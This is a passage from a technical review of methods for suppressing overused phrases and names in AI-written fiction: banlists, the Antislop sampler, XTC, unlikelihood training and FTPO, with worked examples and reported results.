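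Penalizing the raw count also makes stories shorter, because a longer story has more chances to include a listed phrase. If listed phrases turn up at random about twice per thousand words, 37 percent of 500-word stories will contain none, but only 2 percent of 2,000-word stories will. Scoring the rate per thousand words largely avoids this.

### When another reward favours the same effect

Developers usually train for other things at the same time, such as raters' preferences. If $r(y)$ stands for all the other rewards, the same derivation gives

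$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{(r(y) - \lambda n(y))/\beta}$$

Suppose raters enjoy a dramatic contrast, and a model can write one moment of a story in three ways. "It wasn't fear, it was recognition" contains a listed construction. "Fear would have been simpler. This was recognition" makes the same contrast in an unlisted form. "She recognized him" is plain. The table shows the percentages if either contrast earns a reward of $2\beta$ and the listed one also incurs a penalty of $4\beta$. The figures are again invented.

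| Wording | Original model | Penalty only | Reward only | Both | Both, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed contrast | 10 | 0.2 | 37.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Unlisted contrast | 5 | 5.5 | 18.9 | 30.0 | 76.2 |
| Plain | 85 | 94.3 | 43.4 | 68.9 | 23.7 |

With only the penalty, the unlisted contrast rises from 5 to 5.5 percent, which is replacement by proportion, as with the names. When the reward is added, it rises to 30 percent, which is replacement by reward. An evaluator who counted only the listed wording would call the training a success, because that wording has fallen by 89 percent. But the model now writes a contrast of either kind 31 percent of the time, up from 15 percent.

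The penalty did help, since the reward alone would have produced a contrast 57 percent of the time. But a second round of training, starting from the new model, erases the improvement. The reward again multiplies the probability of the unlisted contrast, which the penalty doesn't cover, and it rises to 76 percent.

A longer banlist may stop replacement by proportion if no phrase in the tail is much likelier than the others. It works poorly against replacement by reward, because raters who enjoy contrasts will also reward the next form of contrast that isn't on the list. The developer would have to change the reward, such as the reward for a playful personality that led ChatGPT to mention goblins.

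GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that when $\beta$ is 0.001, a value they describe as common, even a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward of two texts about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, if both were equally likely before training. Real training never gets that far, but it shifts probability in the same direction.

By the same formula, for an original story to become as likely as a dull one that starts out 1,000 times as likely, its reward must be higher by $\beta \log 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. If neither story contains a banned phrase, a phrase penalty doesn't contribute to this difference, but a positive criterion could supply all of it.

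GX-Chen and colleagues turn this calculation into a training method. Among texts above a quality threshold, they raise the reward of the rarer ones so that all should become equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related correction, dividing each outcome's reward by its probability so that common successes receive less reward. It argues that maximizing average reward itself narrows a model's output, and that the KL penalty only resists this narrowing. Unlike a banlist, both corrections reward rarity directly. But someone still has to decide which rare texts are good, a difficult judgment in fiction and one that phrase lists avoid.

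### Why some phrases are so likely to begin with

What replaces a banned phrase depends on what the model already favours, so it matters how those preferences arose. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason. They found 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.2 to 14.4 uses per million words in the abstracts.

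The training data seemed an unlikely cause, because the words were far rarer in other scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria, but Juzek and Ward found no support for this in samples of English from different countries.

A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 gave better evidence. Abstracts by people and by ChatGPT were about equally predictable for the version without fine-tuning or human feedback, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable for the chat version. This points to the later stages of training, although features of the text other than the 21 words could explain the difference.

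Juzek and Ward then asked people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. They found no significant preference overall, but people tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. Their later study, which showed a 52.4 percent preference for overused words, had a similar split. In most pairs, people chose the version with more of these words 54.5 percent of the time, but when that version contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6 percent of the time.

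Under the training formula, such a weak preference could have a large effect. Reward models usually treat the log odds of choosing one text over another as the difference between their rewards, so a 52.4 percent preference means a reward difference of 0.096. That difference multiplies the probability of the preferred text relative to the other by 2.6 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by about 15,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01. These factors apply to whole abstracts that differ in several words, so they can't predict the rise of any one word.

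The results for "delve" and "nuanced" suggest that raters start to dislike a word once they recognize it as typical of AI. The evidence is weak, because the first experiment was small and Juzek and Ward hadn't planned the comparison for "nuanced". But if this explanation is right, preference training could replace the words it had made too common, even without a banlist. Raters would mark down the well-known words but still reward the general style, so less familiar words in the same style would become more common.

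Raters' taste for answers that a pretrained model already found likely may be a more general cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias and trace it to people's liking for things that are familiar and easy to process. They describe the reward learned from raters (leaving out random noise) as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and its probability under a pretrained model stands in for how typical it is. From the helpfulness marks of 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Some of this may not be bias, since an answer can be more typical because it is clearer.

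Putting this reward into the training formula gives

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

When many answers are equally good, as is common in fiction, only the first factor distinguishes them. Its exponent is greater than 1, so it exaggerates the differences that were already there. Imagine a pretrained model that chooses Elara 4 percent of the time, Lyra 2 percent and 94 other names 1 percent each. With $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3, and Elara rises to 39 percent. (The measured values of $\alpha$ can't simply go into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues used the log probability per token rather than that of the whole answer.)

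Typicality bias, raters' preference for typical text, makes a banlist less useful for originality. The bias shifts the odds between two stories toward the duller one, and a phrase penalty doesn't change those odds when neither story contains a banned phrase.

The theory explains stock phrases better than it explains the name Elara. Hamilton and Mimno found the name only 1.2 times per million words in the fiction from OLMo 3's pretraining data, compared with 108 times in the stories used after pretraining and 1,221 times in the stories that the four models wrote. If raters simply preferred typical names, we would expect names like Sarah or Emma. Elara may be typical of a certain kind of gentle fantasy story, but that is a guess. Later training also doesn't always narrow a model's choices. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuning on example texts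 can raise or lower a model's variety toward that of the examples.

### Fixed and recomputed lists

A list that was accurate for one model can become useless once developers train the model to avoid what's on it. If the list contains only Elara, the model in the first example gets a perfect score even though it chooses Lyra 33 percent of the time.

A developer can instead rebuild the list from the model's latest writing after each round. Three rounds are enough in the first names example, but no number of rounds is enough if each name is half as likely as the one before. In the contrast example, the new list may be empty, because a model that words every contrast differently never repeats one phrase often enough to qualify. The old items also have to stay on the list. If Elara is removed from the blocking software's list because the name has become rare, it will return, since the underlying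 model hasn't changed.

A running count updates the list after every story. In *Character-Name Concentration*, the model proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each. A program then picks one set, using weights of the same form as the penalized-training formula. The penalty depends on how often the names have appeared, either in an earlier sample from the same model or in the current run, so a new favourite soon becomes less likely too. In an idealized version, the share $f(y)$ of each name settles where

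$$f(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\kappa f(y)}$$

and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa$ at 20, the names in the first example settle at about 12 percent for Elara, 10 for Lyra, 8 for Kael and 2.3 for each of the others. Elara still leads, but no replacement takes over.

The measured results are consistent with this. The most frequent name accounted for more than 20 percent of characters without a ban, 8 percent with a fixed list of 20 names, and 2.6 percent with a strict version of the running count. Much of the drop from 8 to 2.6 percent came from asking for several sets of names, which lowered the figure to 4.6 percent without any count. Without the count, Elara remained the top name of Qwen 3.5 9B throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9 to 12 percent of characters. When the count was used, Elara dropped out and Kaelen led at 4 to 6 percent.

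Recomputing also needs a stopping point. Under the strict running count, names repeat less often than in human fiction, and the paper does not establish the right level of repetition. Once the remaining names are about equally likely, banning the most likely one only removes a good name.

### What only measurement can settle

The two kinds of replacement should change the probabilities of the alternatives differently. If replacement is by proportion, all the alternatives at the point where a banned phrase would have begun should become more likely by the same factor. If it is by reward, those with a similar effect should rise by a larger factor. After training against "her heart hammered", for example, a researcher could check whether the probability of "her pulse raced" rose by a larger factor than that of "she put down the cup".

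Real training may not follow either pattern exactly. The formulas treat every text as a separate item, but a neural network uses the same weights for related words. Training against "shimmered" might therefore make "glimmered" less common too, which is the opposite of a balloon effect. Some methods deliberately avoid redistributing probability in proportion. The FTPO method of Paech and colleagues raises several chosen alternatives above the banned token and holds the rest of the vocabulary near its original scores, so the chosen words become more likely relative to the others.

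Training also can only reward sentences that the model generates, so an original wording that is rare enough may stay rare even when the reward would favour it.

The theory predicts that listed phrases will become rarer and other wording more common. Whether a few replacements dominate depends on how the model spread probability over the less likely alternatives and on the other rewards used in training. Outsiders rarely know either for a commercial model. They can look for new tics by comparing successive versions, but developers change many things between versions, so a new tic may not come from the ban. The effect on originality depends on how much more often readers find stories original when they lack the listed phrases, which can only be measured by asking readers.

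## Experiments that block phrases while the model writes

The simplest way to keep a phrase out of a story is to tell the model not to use it. Other methods leave the prompt unchanged and change the probabilities of tokens as the model writes. Neither approach alters the model, so researchers can compare its output with and without a ban.

### Telling the model what to avoid

Naming a forbidden word might make a model more likely to use it, much as people who are told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, tested this with conversations that were likely to lead to a particular subject, such as American universities. They told four models to avoid that subject and discuss a related one, then had GPT-4 check the replies. Only the smallest model, OpenHermes 7B, got worse, mentioning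 the forbidden subject in 36 percent of its replies with the instruction and 33 percent without it. The instruction made no difference to a larger version of the same model, but it lowered the rate from 33 to 25 percent for Llama 2 13B Chat and from 33 to 13 percent for GPT-4.

Paech and colleagues cite this work when they warn that prohibitions may backfire. A rise of three percentage points in one small, old model is weak support for that warning, and the other results suggest that better models follow the instruction.

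Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested bans on single words using 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". Rana first measured how likely a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was to give that answer, then told the model not to use the word and drew 16 answers to each prompt. The banned word still appeared in 5 percent of answers when its original probability was below 20 percent, and in 44 percent when it was at least 80 percent.

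The instruction failed most often on the most likely words, but it also lowered their probability the most, by about 56 percentage points on average, judging by Rana's figures. For words that began below 20 percent, it made almost no difference and may have raised the probability slightly. This matters for anyone who pastes a long list of banned phrases into a prompt, because most of those phrases are unlikely at any given point in a story. The results may not carry over to stories, though, since a story usually gives a model many more good alternatives than a quiz question does.

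Naming the word sometimes raised its probability. This happened for 27 percent of the prompts where the model's most likely answer then broke the rule, and for 13 percent of those where it didn't. Part of that gap is expected, because raising the word's probability makes the model more likely to break the rule. In most failures, the instruction barely changed the probability or didn't lower it enough.

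The game of Taboo is a little closer to real writing. A player describes a word without using five related words, and the others try to guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two models describe the words on 194 Italian cards. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt helped both models. Google's Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 34 percent of its descriptions without the list and 91 percent with it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b improved from 25 to 72 percent without step-by-step reasoning, and reached 97 percent with reasoning.

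The instruction may have made the descriptions worse, though. People guessed the word from 23 percent of the descriptions models wrote under it, compared with 38 percent when software blocked the forbidden words instead. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the models overly cautious and vague. The percentages are consistent with 15 correct guesses out of 64 and 24 out of 63, so the gap could also be due to chance.

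### Banning tokens

Software can keep a token out of a text by making its logit so low that softmax gives it practically no chance. But phrases consist of several tokens, and so do many words. If the software bans the first token of a phrase, it also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model might build from the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token to block "catatonic" would also block the word "cat".

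Token bans block more ordinary words as the list grows. In tests by Paech and colleagues, GPT-5 rated the writing quality of stories by the unmodified gemma-3-12b at an average of 68 out of 100. With token bans enforcing a list of 8,000 patterns, the average fell to 28, and the stories were repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The researchers considered the method unusable even at 2,000 patterns.

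Trying to catch related words makes the problem worse. In one version of the Taboo experiment, the software banned every token that shared a beginning with the stem of a forbidden word. One card forbade the exclamation "per la miseria", whose first two words mean "for" and "the". The software treated those words as forbidden stems and blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles. On average, it blocked 469 of about 262,000 tokens per card. Gemma still followed the rules 98.5 percent of the time, but its descriptions were limited to 30 words, and a long story would need the blocked words far more often.

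Hobbyists have run into the same problem. Sukino, who publishes a banlist for role-play software, warns that using the list in programs that can ban only single tokens will break the model. According to Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, the company removed the Banned Words feature from its commercial game because it was ineffective for the problems players wanted to solve.

### The Antislop sampler

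The sampler that Paech and colleagues built avoids most of this damage by waiting until the whole phrase has appeared. It works in four steps:

1. It records every token the model writes, along with the probabilities at that point.
2. After each new token, it searches the text for banned words, phrases and sentence patterns.
3. When it finds one, it goes back to the first token of the phrase and reduces that token's probability.
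4. It discards implausible candidates, draws a token from the rest, and lets the model continue from there.

The reduction in the third step depends on a ban strength $s$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

At 0 the probability doesn't change. At 0.2 the sampler divides it by 100, and at 1 by ten billion, which is effectively a total ban. The fourth step uses a filter called min-p, which discards every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's.

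Intermediate strengths give a "soft ban", which allows a listed word when nothing else fits. In the paper's example, "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "Mural", 0.0005. With $s$ at 0.2, the sampler cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5 percent as likely, and the filter discards anything less than 10 percent as likely as the top candidate, so only "Tapestry" remains. The sampler chooses it again and then ignores the violation at that spot, since otherwise it would keep going back forever.

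With $s$ at 0.4, the probability of "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099, which is lower than that of "Mural". Both would pass the filter, and if there were no other candidates, the model would choose "Mural" about five times in six. A setting of 0.4 worked best in the paper's own test, although this example makes it seem too strong. In that test, the sampler removed about 90 percent of the listed patterns from ordinary stories, but allowed them freely when the model was told to write a story that used a listed phrase exactly three times. That instruction presumably makes the alternatives even less likely than "Mural" was.

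### Why going back is only an approximation

An ideal ban would leave the model's distribution over clean texts as it was, apart from scaling it up in proportion. To achieve this one token at a time, a sampler would have to weight each possible token $t$ by $C(t)$, the chance that the rest of the text will contain no banned phrase if the model chooses $t$:

$$q(t) \propto p(t)\,C(t)$$

Calculating $C(t)$ exactly would require considering every possible continuation of the text. The Antislop sampler instead revises a single choice after a banned phrase appears.

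Suppose a model starts a sentence with "Her" 60 percent of the time and "She" 40 percent. Half of the "Her" sentences continue as "Her heart hammered", which is on the list, and the other half as "Her brother". $C$ is then 0.5 for "Her" and 1 for "She", so the ideal ban produces "Her brother" in 43 percent of sentences and "She" in 57 percent. The sampler at full strength produces them in 30 and 70 percent, because each time "Her heart hammered" appears, it goes back and rules out every continuation that starts with "Her", including "Her brother". This is a milder form of the problem with token bans, since the sampler blocks harmless wording only after a banned phrase has appeared.

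The sampler also never changes the text before the banned phrase. If the list contains only "spine", a model that has already written "shivers down her" is very likely to finish the cliché with another part of the body. Sukino avoids this by banning earlier strings, such as "shivers down" and "sends shive", so that the wording has to change sooner.

### What the sampler achieved

At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern, even with 8,000 on the list, and GPT-5 rated the stories slightly better than the unmodified model's. Using a list of regular expressions, the sampler also eliminated the "not X, but Y" construction from the writing of another model, Qwen3 4B.

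GPT-5's scores are good evidence that the sampler doesn't damage the prose, since GPT-5 easily detected the damage from token bans. They are much weaker evidence that the stories became better or more original. The rubric covered spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, but not originality. Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the quality tests with human raters.

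The sampler is also slow, because the model has to rewrite a passage every time the sampler goes back, sometimes hundreds of times in one text. A story took about three times as long to generate with 1,000 patterns and about 25 times as long with 8,000. The researchers describe these slowdowns as worst cases, since most users need far fewer patterns. In October 2024, KoboldCpp, a program for running language models, added phrase banning based on the same principle, with a limit of 48 phrases.

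Candussio and colleagues tried a similar method in the Taboo experiment. Their software went back whenever the model completed a word that shared a stem with a forbidden one. Gemma followed the rules 96 percent of the time, but gpt-oss-20b with reasoning followed them only 87 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when it was given a simple instruction. This was mainly because it more often made the more serious mistake of writing the word it was supposed to describe, which the software didn't block because it wasn't on the list.

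### XTC: removing likely words without a list

XTC, short for Exclude Top Choices, doesn't need a list. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, under the username p-e-w (2024), proposed it in *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)* to break clichés and make models more creative. At each step, it looks for tokens with a probability above a threshold, usually 10 percent. If there is only one, XTC does nothing, so a model can still finish "2 + 2 =" correctly. If there are two or more, it sometimes removes all of them except the least likely. Another setting controls how often this happens, and p-e-w recommends half the time.

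After "shivers down her", a model might give "spine" a probability of 71 percent and "back" 12 percent. When XTC removes "spine", the probability of "back" rises to 41 percent. p-e-w jokingly admits that some readers may find "shivers down her back" just as bad.

XTC can produce replacement tics too. In the earlier example, a model names its heroine Elara 40 percent of the time, Lyra 20 percent and Kael 10 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, XTC removes Elara and Lyra whenever it acts. If it acts every time, Kael becomes the most common name at 25 percent, just as if someone had banned the other two. If it acts half the time, Elara still leads with 20 percent and Kael follows with 17.5. The chance that two heroines share a name is 21 percent without XTC, 9 percent if it acts half the time and 8 percent if it acts every time, so acting half the time gives almost as much variety.

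Paech and colleagues object that a model's most likely tokens aren't necessarily the ones it overuses. Sometimes a word is the most likely because it is the right one. One early user of XTC complained that a large model had started to make silly mistakes, such as "He got out of the car and drove off." Others found that it produced long, dense blocks of text, because XTC sometimes removed the tokens that would have ended a paragraph or the reply. The developers who added XTC to their software decided to exempt those tokens.

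Even so, unlike the Antislop sampler, XTC has been tested with human readers. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *XTC*, used prompts from EQ-Bench to generate 100 pairs of texts with Gemma 3 27B, applying XTC at every opportunity in one text of each pair. Three people judged each pair without knowing which text was which, and they preferred the XTC version for creativity and interest 62.3 percent of the time. With 300 judgments, this result would be very unlikely if readers had no preference. Two model judges scored a separate set of texts and found no clear change in overall quality.

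When the researchers generated eight responses to each of 24 prompts, responses to the same prompt also overlapped less with XTC than without it. Within a text, the share of distinct two-word sequences rose by 11 to 15 percent across four models. These results suggest that moving a model away from its most likely wording can make its writing seem more creative. Whether removing clichés has the same effect remains untested here, because XTC removes likely words of every kind and the readers didn't judge clichés separately.

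### What gets past a ban

A model that can't use a word in one form may use it in another. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, training a system to translate English into Czech while avoiding any words listed alongside the text. The system first translated the text without a list. The researchers then listed the words in its translation that a human translator hadn't used, and the system translated the text again. Only 9 percent of the listed words came back in the same form, but 34 percent came back when other forms were counted.

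In one sentence, four of the eight forbidden words returned with different endings, and a fifth returned in an alternative spelling, "diskuzi" instead of "diskusi". Elsewhere, the system put a quotation mark before a forbidden word, which split the word into tokens the ban didn't cover. Jon and colleagues then trained a version to avoid word stems instead. The gap between exact and related forms narrowed, but only because more exact matches got through. The share of listed words that returned in any form rose from 34 to 39 percent.

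These figures probably overstate the problem for English fiction, because Czech words have many endings and a translator has to keep the meaning. But the problem doesn't disappear with better models. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned about the Taboo instruction, it never used a forbidden word exactly as it appeared on the card, though it still sometimes used related forms.

People who maintain banlists try to anticipate these variants. Sukino's list has 80 entries for the image of shining eyes alone. The entries combine "eye" and "eyes" with different openings, such as "her" and "their", and with clipped endings, such as "twinkl" and "sparkl". The ending "sparkl" catches "sparkle", "sparkled" and "sparkling", but a model can still write "her gaze sparkled" because the entries only cover "eye" and "eyes".

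Candussio and colleagues tried to suppress the idea instead of the wording. They found a feature inside Gemma that was active for each forbidden word, then pushed the model's internal state away from those features as it wrote. Only about 56 percent of the descriptions followed the rules, far fewer than with an ordinary instruction. People could still guess the forbidden word from 31 percent of the descriptions, so the method was no better than the instruction at keeping the ideas out.

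In an English novel, replacing a banned phrase with a new one that has the same effect is a greater concern than changing a word ending. The suppression rate in the Antislop tests can't detect such replacements because it counts only patterns on the original list. A story in which the model replaced every "voice barely above a whisper" with "words softer than breath" would score 100 percent.

The software that Paech and colleagues released can analyse the stories again after the first ban. According to a comment in its settings, further rounds "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned". But the settings they published for the 2,000-pattern list add no new patterns in any category after the first round. The sampler would therefore not block a replacement tic that emerged after the first ban, and the tic would not affect the suppression rate.

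## Experiments that train phrases out of the model

Software that blocks phrases has to run whenever the model writes, and a long banlist can make text generation many times slower. Developers can avoid this delay by training the model not to write the phrases. But the training can also affect writing that has nothing to do with the list, because a model uses the same weights for everything.

### Unlikelihood training

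Researchers were training models to avoid unwanted words before chatbots became popular. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) wanted to stop models from repeating themselves within a text. When their model always chose the most likely next token, about 43 percent of the n-grams in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human writing.

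Ordinary training only raises the probability of the token that a human writer used. Welleck and colleagues added a term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens:

$$L = -\log p(x) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the human writer's token, $C$ is the set of unwanted tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. Training minimizes $L$. The new term is close to zero when the unwanted tokens are unlikely and grows without limit as the probability of one of them approaches 1. In one version, $C$ contains the words that have already appeared in the text. In another, the model writes a continuation and $C$ contains the tokens of any phrase it repeats. The second version greatly reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates. Human judges preferred text from models trained with the new term to text from ordinary models that used popular sampling methods.

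A developer could put the first tokens of stock phrases in $C$ instead, but this might create replacement tics. The derivation by Welleck and colleagues implies that the new term raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so tokens that were already likely gain the most. In the earlier names example, Elara starts at 40 percent, Lyra at 20, Kael at 10 and the other thirty names at 1 each. If a developer trains with only the new term, in small steps, until Elara falls to 4 percent, Lyra rises to about 51 percent. Raising the probabilities of all the other names by the same factor would have brought Lyra to only 32 percent. The first term in the formula works against this effect if the human texts use a wide variety of names.

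Preference training can have a similar effect. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that when training makes rejected tokens less likely, it can also make the tokens the model already favoured more likely.

### How FTPO works

Paech and colleagues designed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) for banlists. It trains the model on the places where their sampler went back and chose different wording. Each training example contains a story cut off just before a banned phrase, the token that would have started the phrase, and several plausible alternatives. In the paper's example, the story stops at "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the alternatives are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The published settings discard examples with fewer than four alternatives. They also remove some of the examples for the most frequent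 banned phrases, which would otherwise dominate the training data.

Training adjusts the model's logits at the point where the story stops. The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{moved}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rest}}$$

The first part makes the alternatives more likely than the rejected token. If $\Delta_c$ is the logit of alternative $c$ minus the logit of the rejected token, then

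$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The margin $m$ is the lead each alternative needs over the rejected token. The default is 2, which makes the alternative about 7.4 times as likely. The weight $w_c$ is 1 while the alternative is level or behind, 0.5 when it has half the required lead, and 0 once it has the full lead, so training stops promoting alternatives that are already far enough ahead.

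The second part loosely tethers the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives, which training is supposed to move. These logits can move by 0.5 without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The third part tethers the rest of the vocabulary more tightly. It penalizes any movement and has eight times the weight in the published settings. But it is an average over all the remaining tokens, so it resists a general drift much better than a large change in one token.

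Both tethers work on logits instead of probabilities. Lowering the probability of Elara raises the probability of every other name, and a penalty on changes in probability would push those names back down.

Using several alternatives should also spread the freed probability more evenly. Suppose that training lowers Elara's logit by 3.9, about the average fall for rejected tokens in one of the paper's tests. Lyra and Kael then lead Elara by more than the required margin, so their logits don't need to rise. If Lyra is the only alternative, no other logit has to change, and Lyra ends up at 33 percent, about the same as after an outright ban. If the alternatives are Lyra, Kael and eight of the rarer names, the eight still lack the required lead, so training raises each of them to about 6 percent, and Lyra stays at 20 percent. A real network can't adjust each logit separately, so the result would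 be less tidy.

Paech gives the same reason in Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 article that applies the method to a different problem. Using several alternatives is meant to prevent training from replacing one overused token with another. The reasoning is sound, but Paech and colleagues don't report testing FTPO with only one alternative, so it is unclear how much the additional ones help.

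### FTPO compared with DPO

Paech and colleagues also trained gemma-3-12b with DPO on the same examples, with one acceptable token per example. The table compares the results for banlists of 2,000 and 8,000 patterns. GPT-5 judged the writing quality of ordinary stories, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged long-form stories of about 30,000 tokens. The lexical diversity score combines several measures of how many different words and n-grams the model uses, scaled so that the unmodified model scores 100.

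| Model | Suppression (%) | Writing quality | Lexical diversity | Long-form score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 67.8 | 100 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4 | 68.9 | 101.1 | 47.5 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0 | 63.0 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4 | 67.5 | 95.1 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4 | 54.6 | 73.9 | 26.9 |

FTPO's main advantage is that it damages the model less than DPO does. With 8,000 patterns, FTPO suppressed them only slightly more than DPO, but DPO nearly halved the long-form score and cut lexical diversity by a quarter. With 2,000 patterns, FTPO lowered the long-form score by 3.8 points and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.0 to 55.9 percent. But neither score fell with 8,000 patterns, so these drops may be mostly noise.

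The way DPO uses these examples probably explains much of the damage. For a single pair of tokens, its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta - \Delta_0)}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the acceptable token's lead over the rejected one and $\Delta_0$ is its lead before training. Paech and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Once training has widened the gap by 2, DPO still pushes the two tokens apart with 90 percent of its initial force. Ordinary DPO spreads this pressure over a whole response, but here it all falls on one token.

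If $\beta$ is 1, the force drops to 24 percent at the same point, so DPO should do less harm. In a test with 1,000 patterns, this setting reduced the loss of quality to less than 1 percent, but suppression was only 74.7 percent. FTPO reached 94.4 percent on the same examples, also with a loss of less than 1 percent. This comparison is fairer than the one in the table, and FTPO is still much better at suppression.

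The results for other models were mixed. FTPO suppressed 89 percent of a 1,000-pattern list in Mistral Small, and the quality rating rose slightly. The larger Llama 3.3 70B was more prone to repetition and other damage, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits. Suppression was 66 percent.

The safeguards in the loss turned out to be essential. Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b again with some of them changed:

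| Version of FTPO | Suppression (%) | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 84.5 | 67.9 |
| Margin raised from 2 to 16 | 98.2 | 19.6 |
| No tether on the moved tokens | 94.5 | 39.7 |
| Stronger tether on the moved tokens | 55.9 | 69.7 |

With a margin of 16, training almost never stops promoting an alternative, and the model ended up repeating single words. This version also had the highest suppression rate in the table. A model that repeats one word writes very few stock phrases, so a benchmark that only subtracted marks for clichés would rank it first.

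Li and colleagues found a similar collapse in preference training that, like DPO, only compares responses with each other. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank responses about driving. It picked the best response from new lists 99.5 percent of the time, but 89 percent of the probability that training had freed went to one meaningless token, "textt". Fourteen of the 17 models they tested collapsed in a similar way, but ordinary DPO didn't cause the collapse. They attribute the difference to how large the gap per token must be before a method stops widening it, which fits the effect of FTPO's margin.

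### What replaced the banned phrases

The suppression rate is no better a measure of replacement tics after FTPO than it was for the sampler. The training examples cover only the original tics, because the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list add no new patterns after the first round. According to a comment in the settings file, two rounds are enough to catch most slop, but Paech and colleagues don't report how many new tics appeared after training.

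They do report two indirect signs. FTPO kept lexical diversity between 95 and 102 percent of its original level in every model they trained. This rules out a severe collapse, but a diversity measure would miss many new tics. If 1,000 stories of 1,000 words each contained the same three-word phrase once, the extra copies would make up only about 0.1 percent of trigrams. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, the strictest method of choosing names cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 95 percent, yet the share of distinct word pairs, a similar measure, hardly moved, from 97.6 to 97.0 percent.

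The second sign is the FTPO-trained Gemma's new slop fingerprint, the set of words and phrases it overuses. When Paech and colleagues grouped models and human authors by these patterns, this model came closer to the human authors than any other model they tested. This is better evidence than the first sign because a new fingerprint can include new tics, and it suggests that FTPO didn't just replace one set of typical AI phrases with another. But the comparison uses the ranking of 200 patterns, so a few strong replacement tics would barely change it. Training that removes words all the models overuse, such as "flickered", also inevitably moves a model somewhat away from the others.

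*Character-Name Concentration*, which includes an FTPO-trained version of the larger Gemma 3 27B, comes closest to a direct count. In about 200 stories by each model, the chance that two characters shared a name was 9.1 percent for the original and 4.4 percent for the FTPO version. The most common names in the original's stories were Tiber (68 characters), Elara (42) and Elias (20). In the FTPO version's stories, they were Tiber (47), Elias (18) and Flora (15).

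Flora could be a replacement tic, but even if the original model never used the name, 15 characters is far fewer than Elara's 42. Tiber may have remained because it wasn't on the banlist. Paech and colleagues built their lists from Reddit prompts, whereas the prompts in this study required stories to include five given objects, which may have led to different names.

The paper concludes that FTPO suppresses the names on its list "while new attractors grow", and gives the example of Fitzwilliam, which the FTPO version used for 51 characters. The evidence for new attractors is weak, because those 51 characters come from stories whose prompt also banned the model's 20 most common names. With the same kind of prompt, the original Gemma used Fitzwilliam for 36 characters, so most of the name's popularity can't be due to FTPO. Without that ban in the prompt, Fitzwilliam wasn't among the FTPO version's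 top three names.

In the same paper, FTPO roughly halved the concentration of openings in English stories, which telling models to avoid clichés had generally failed to reduce. The most common Spanish opening was as frequent as before. This pattern would be expected if training on a banlist built from English stories taught the model to avoid particular wording rather than stock openings in general.

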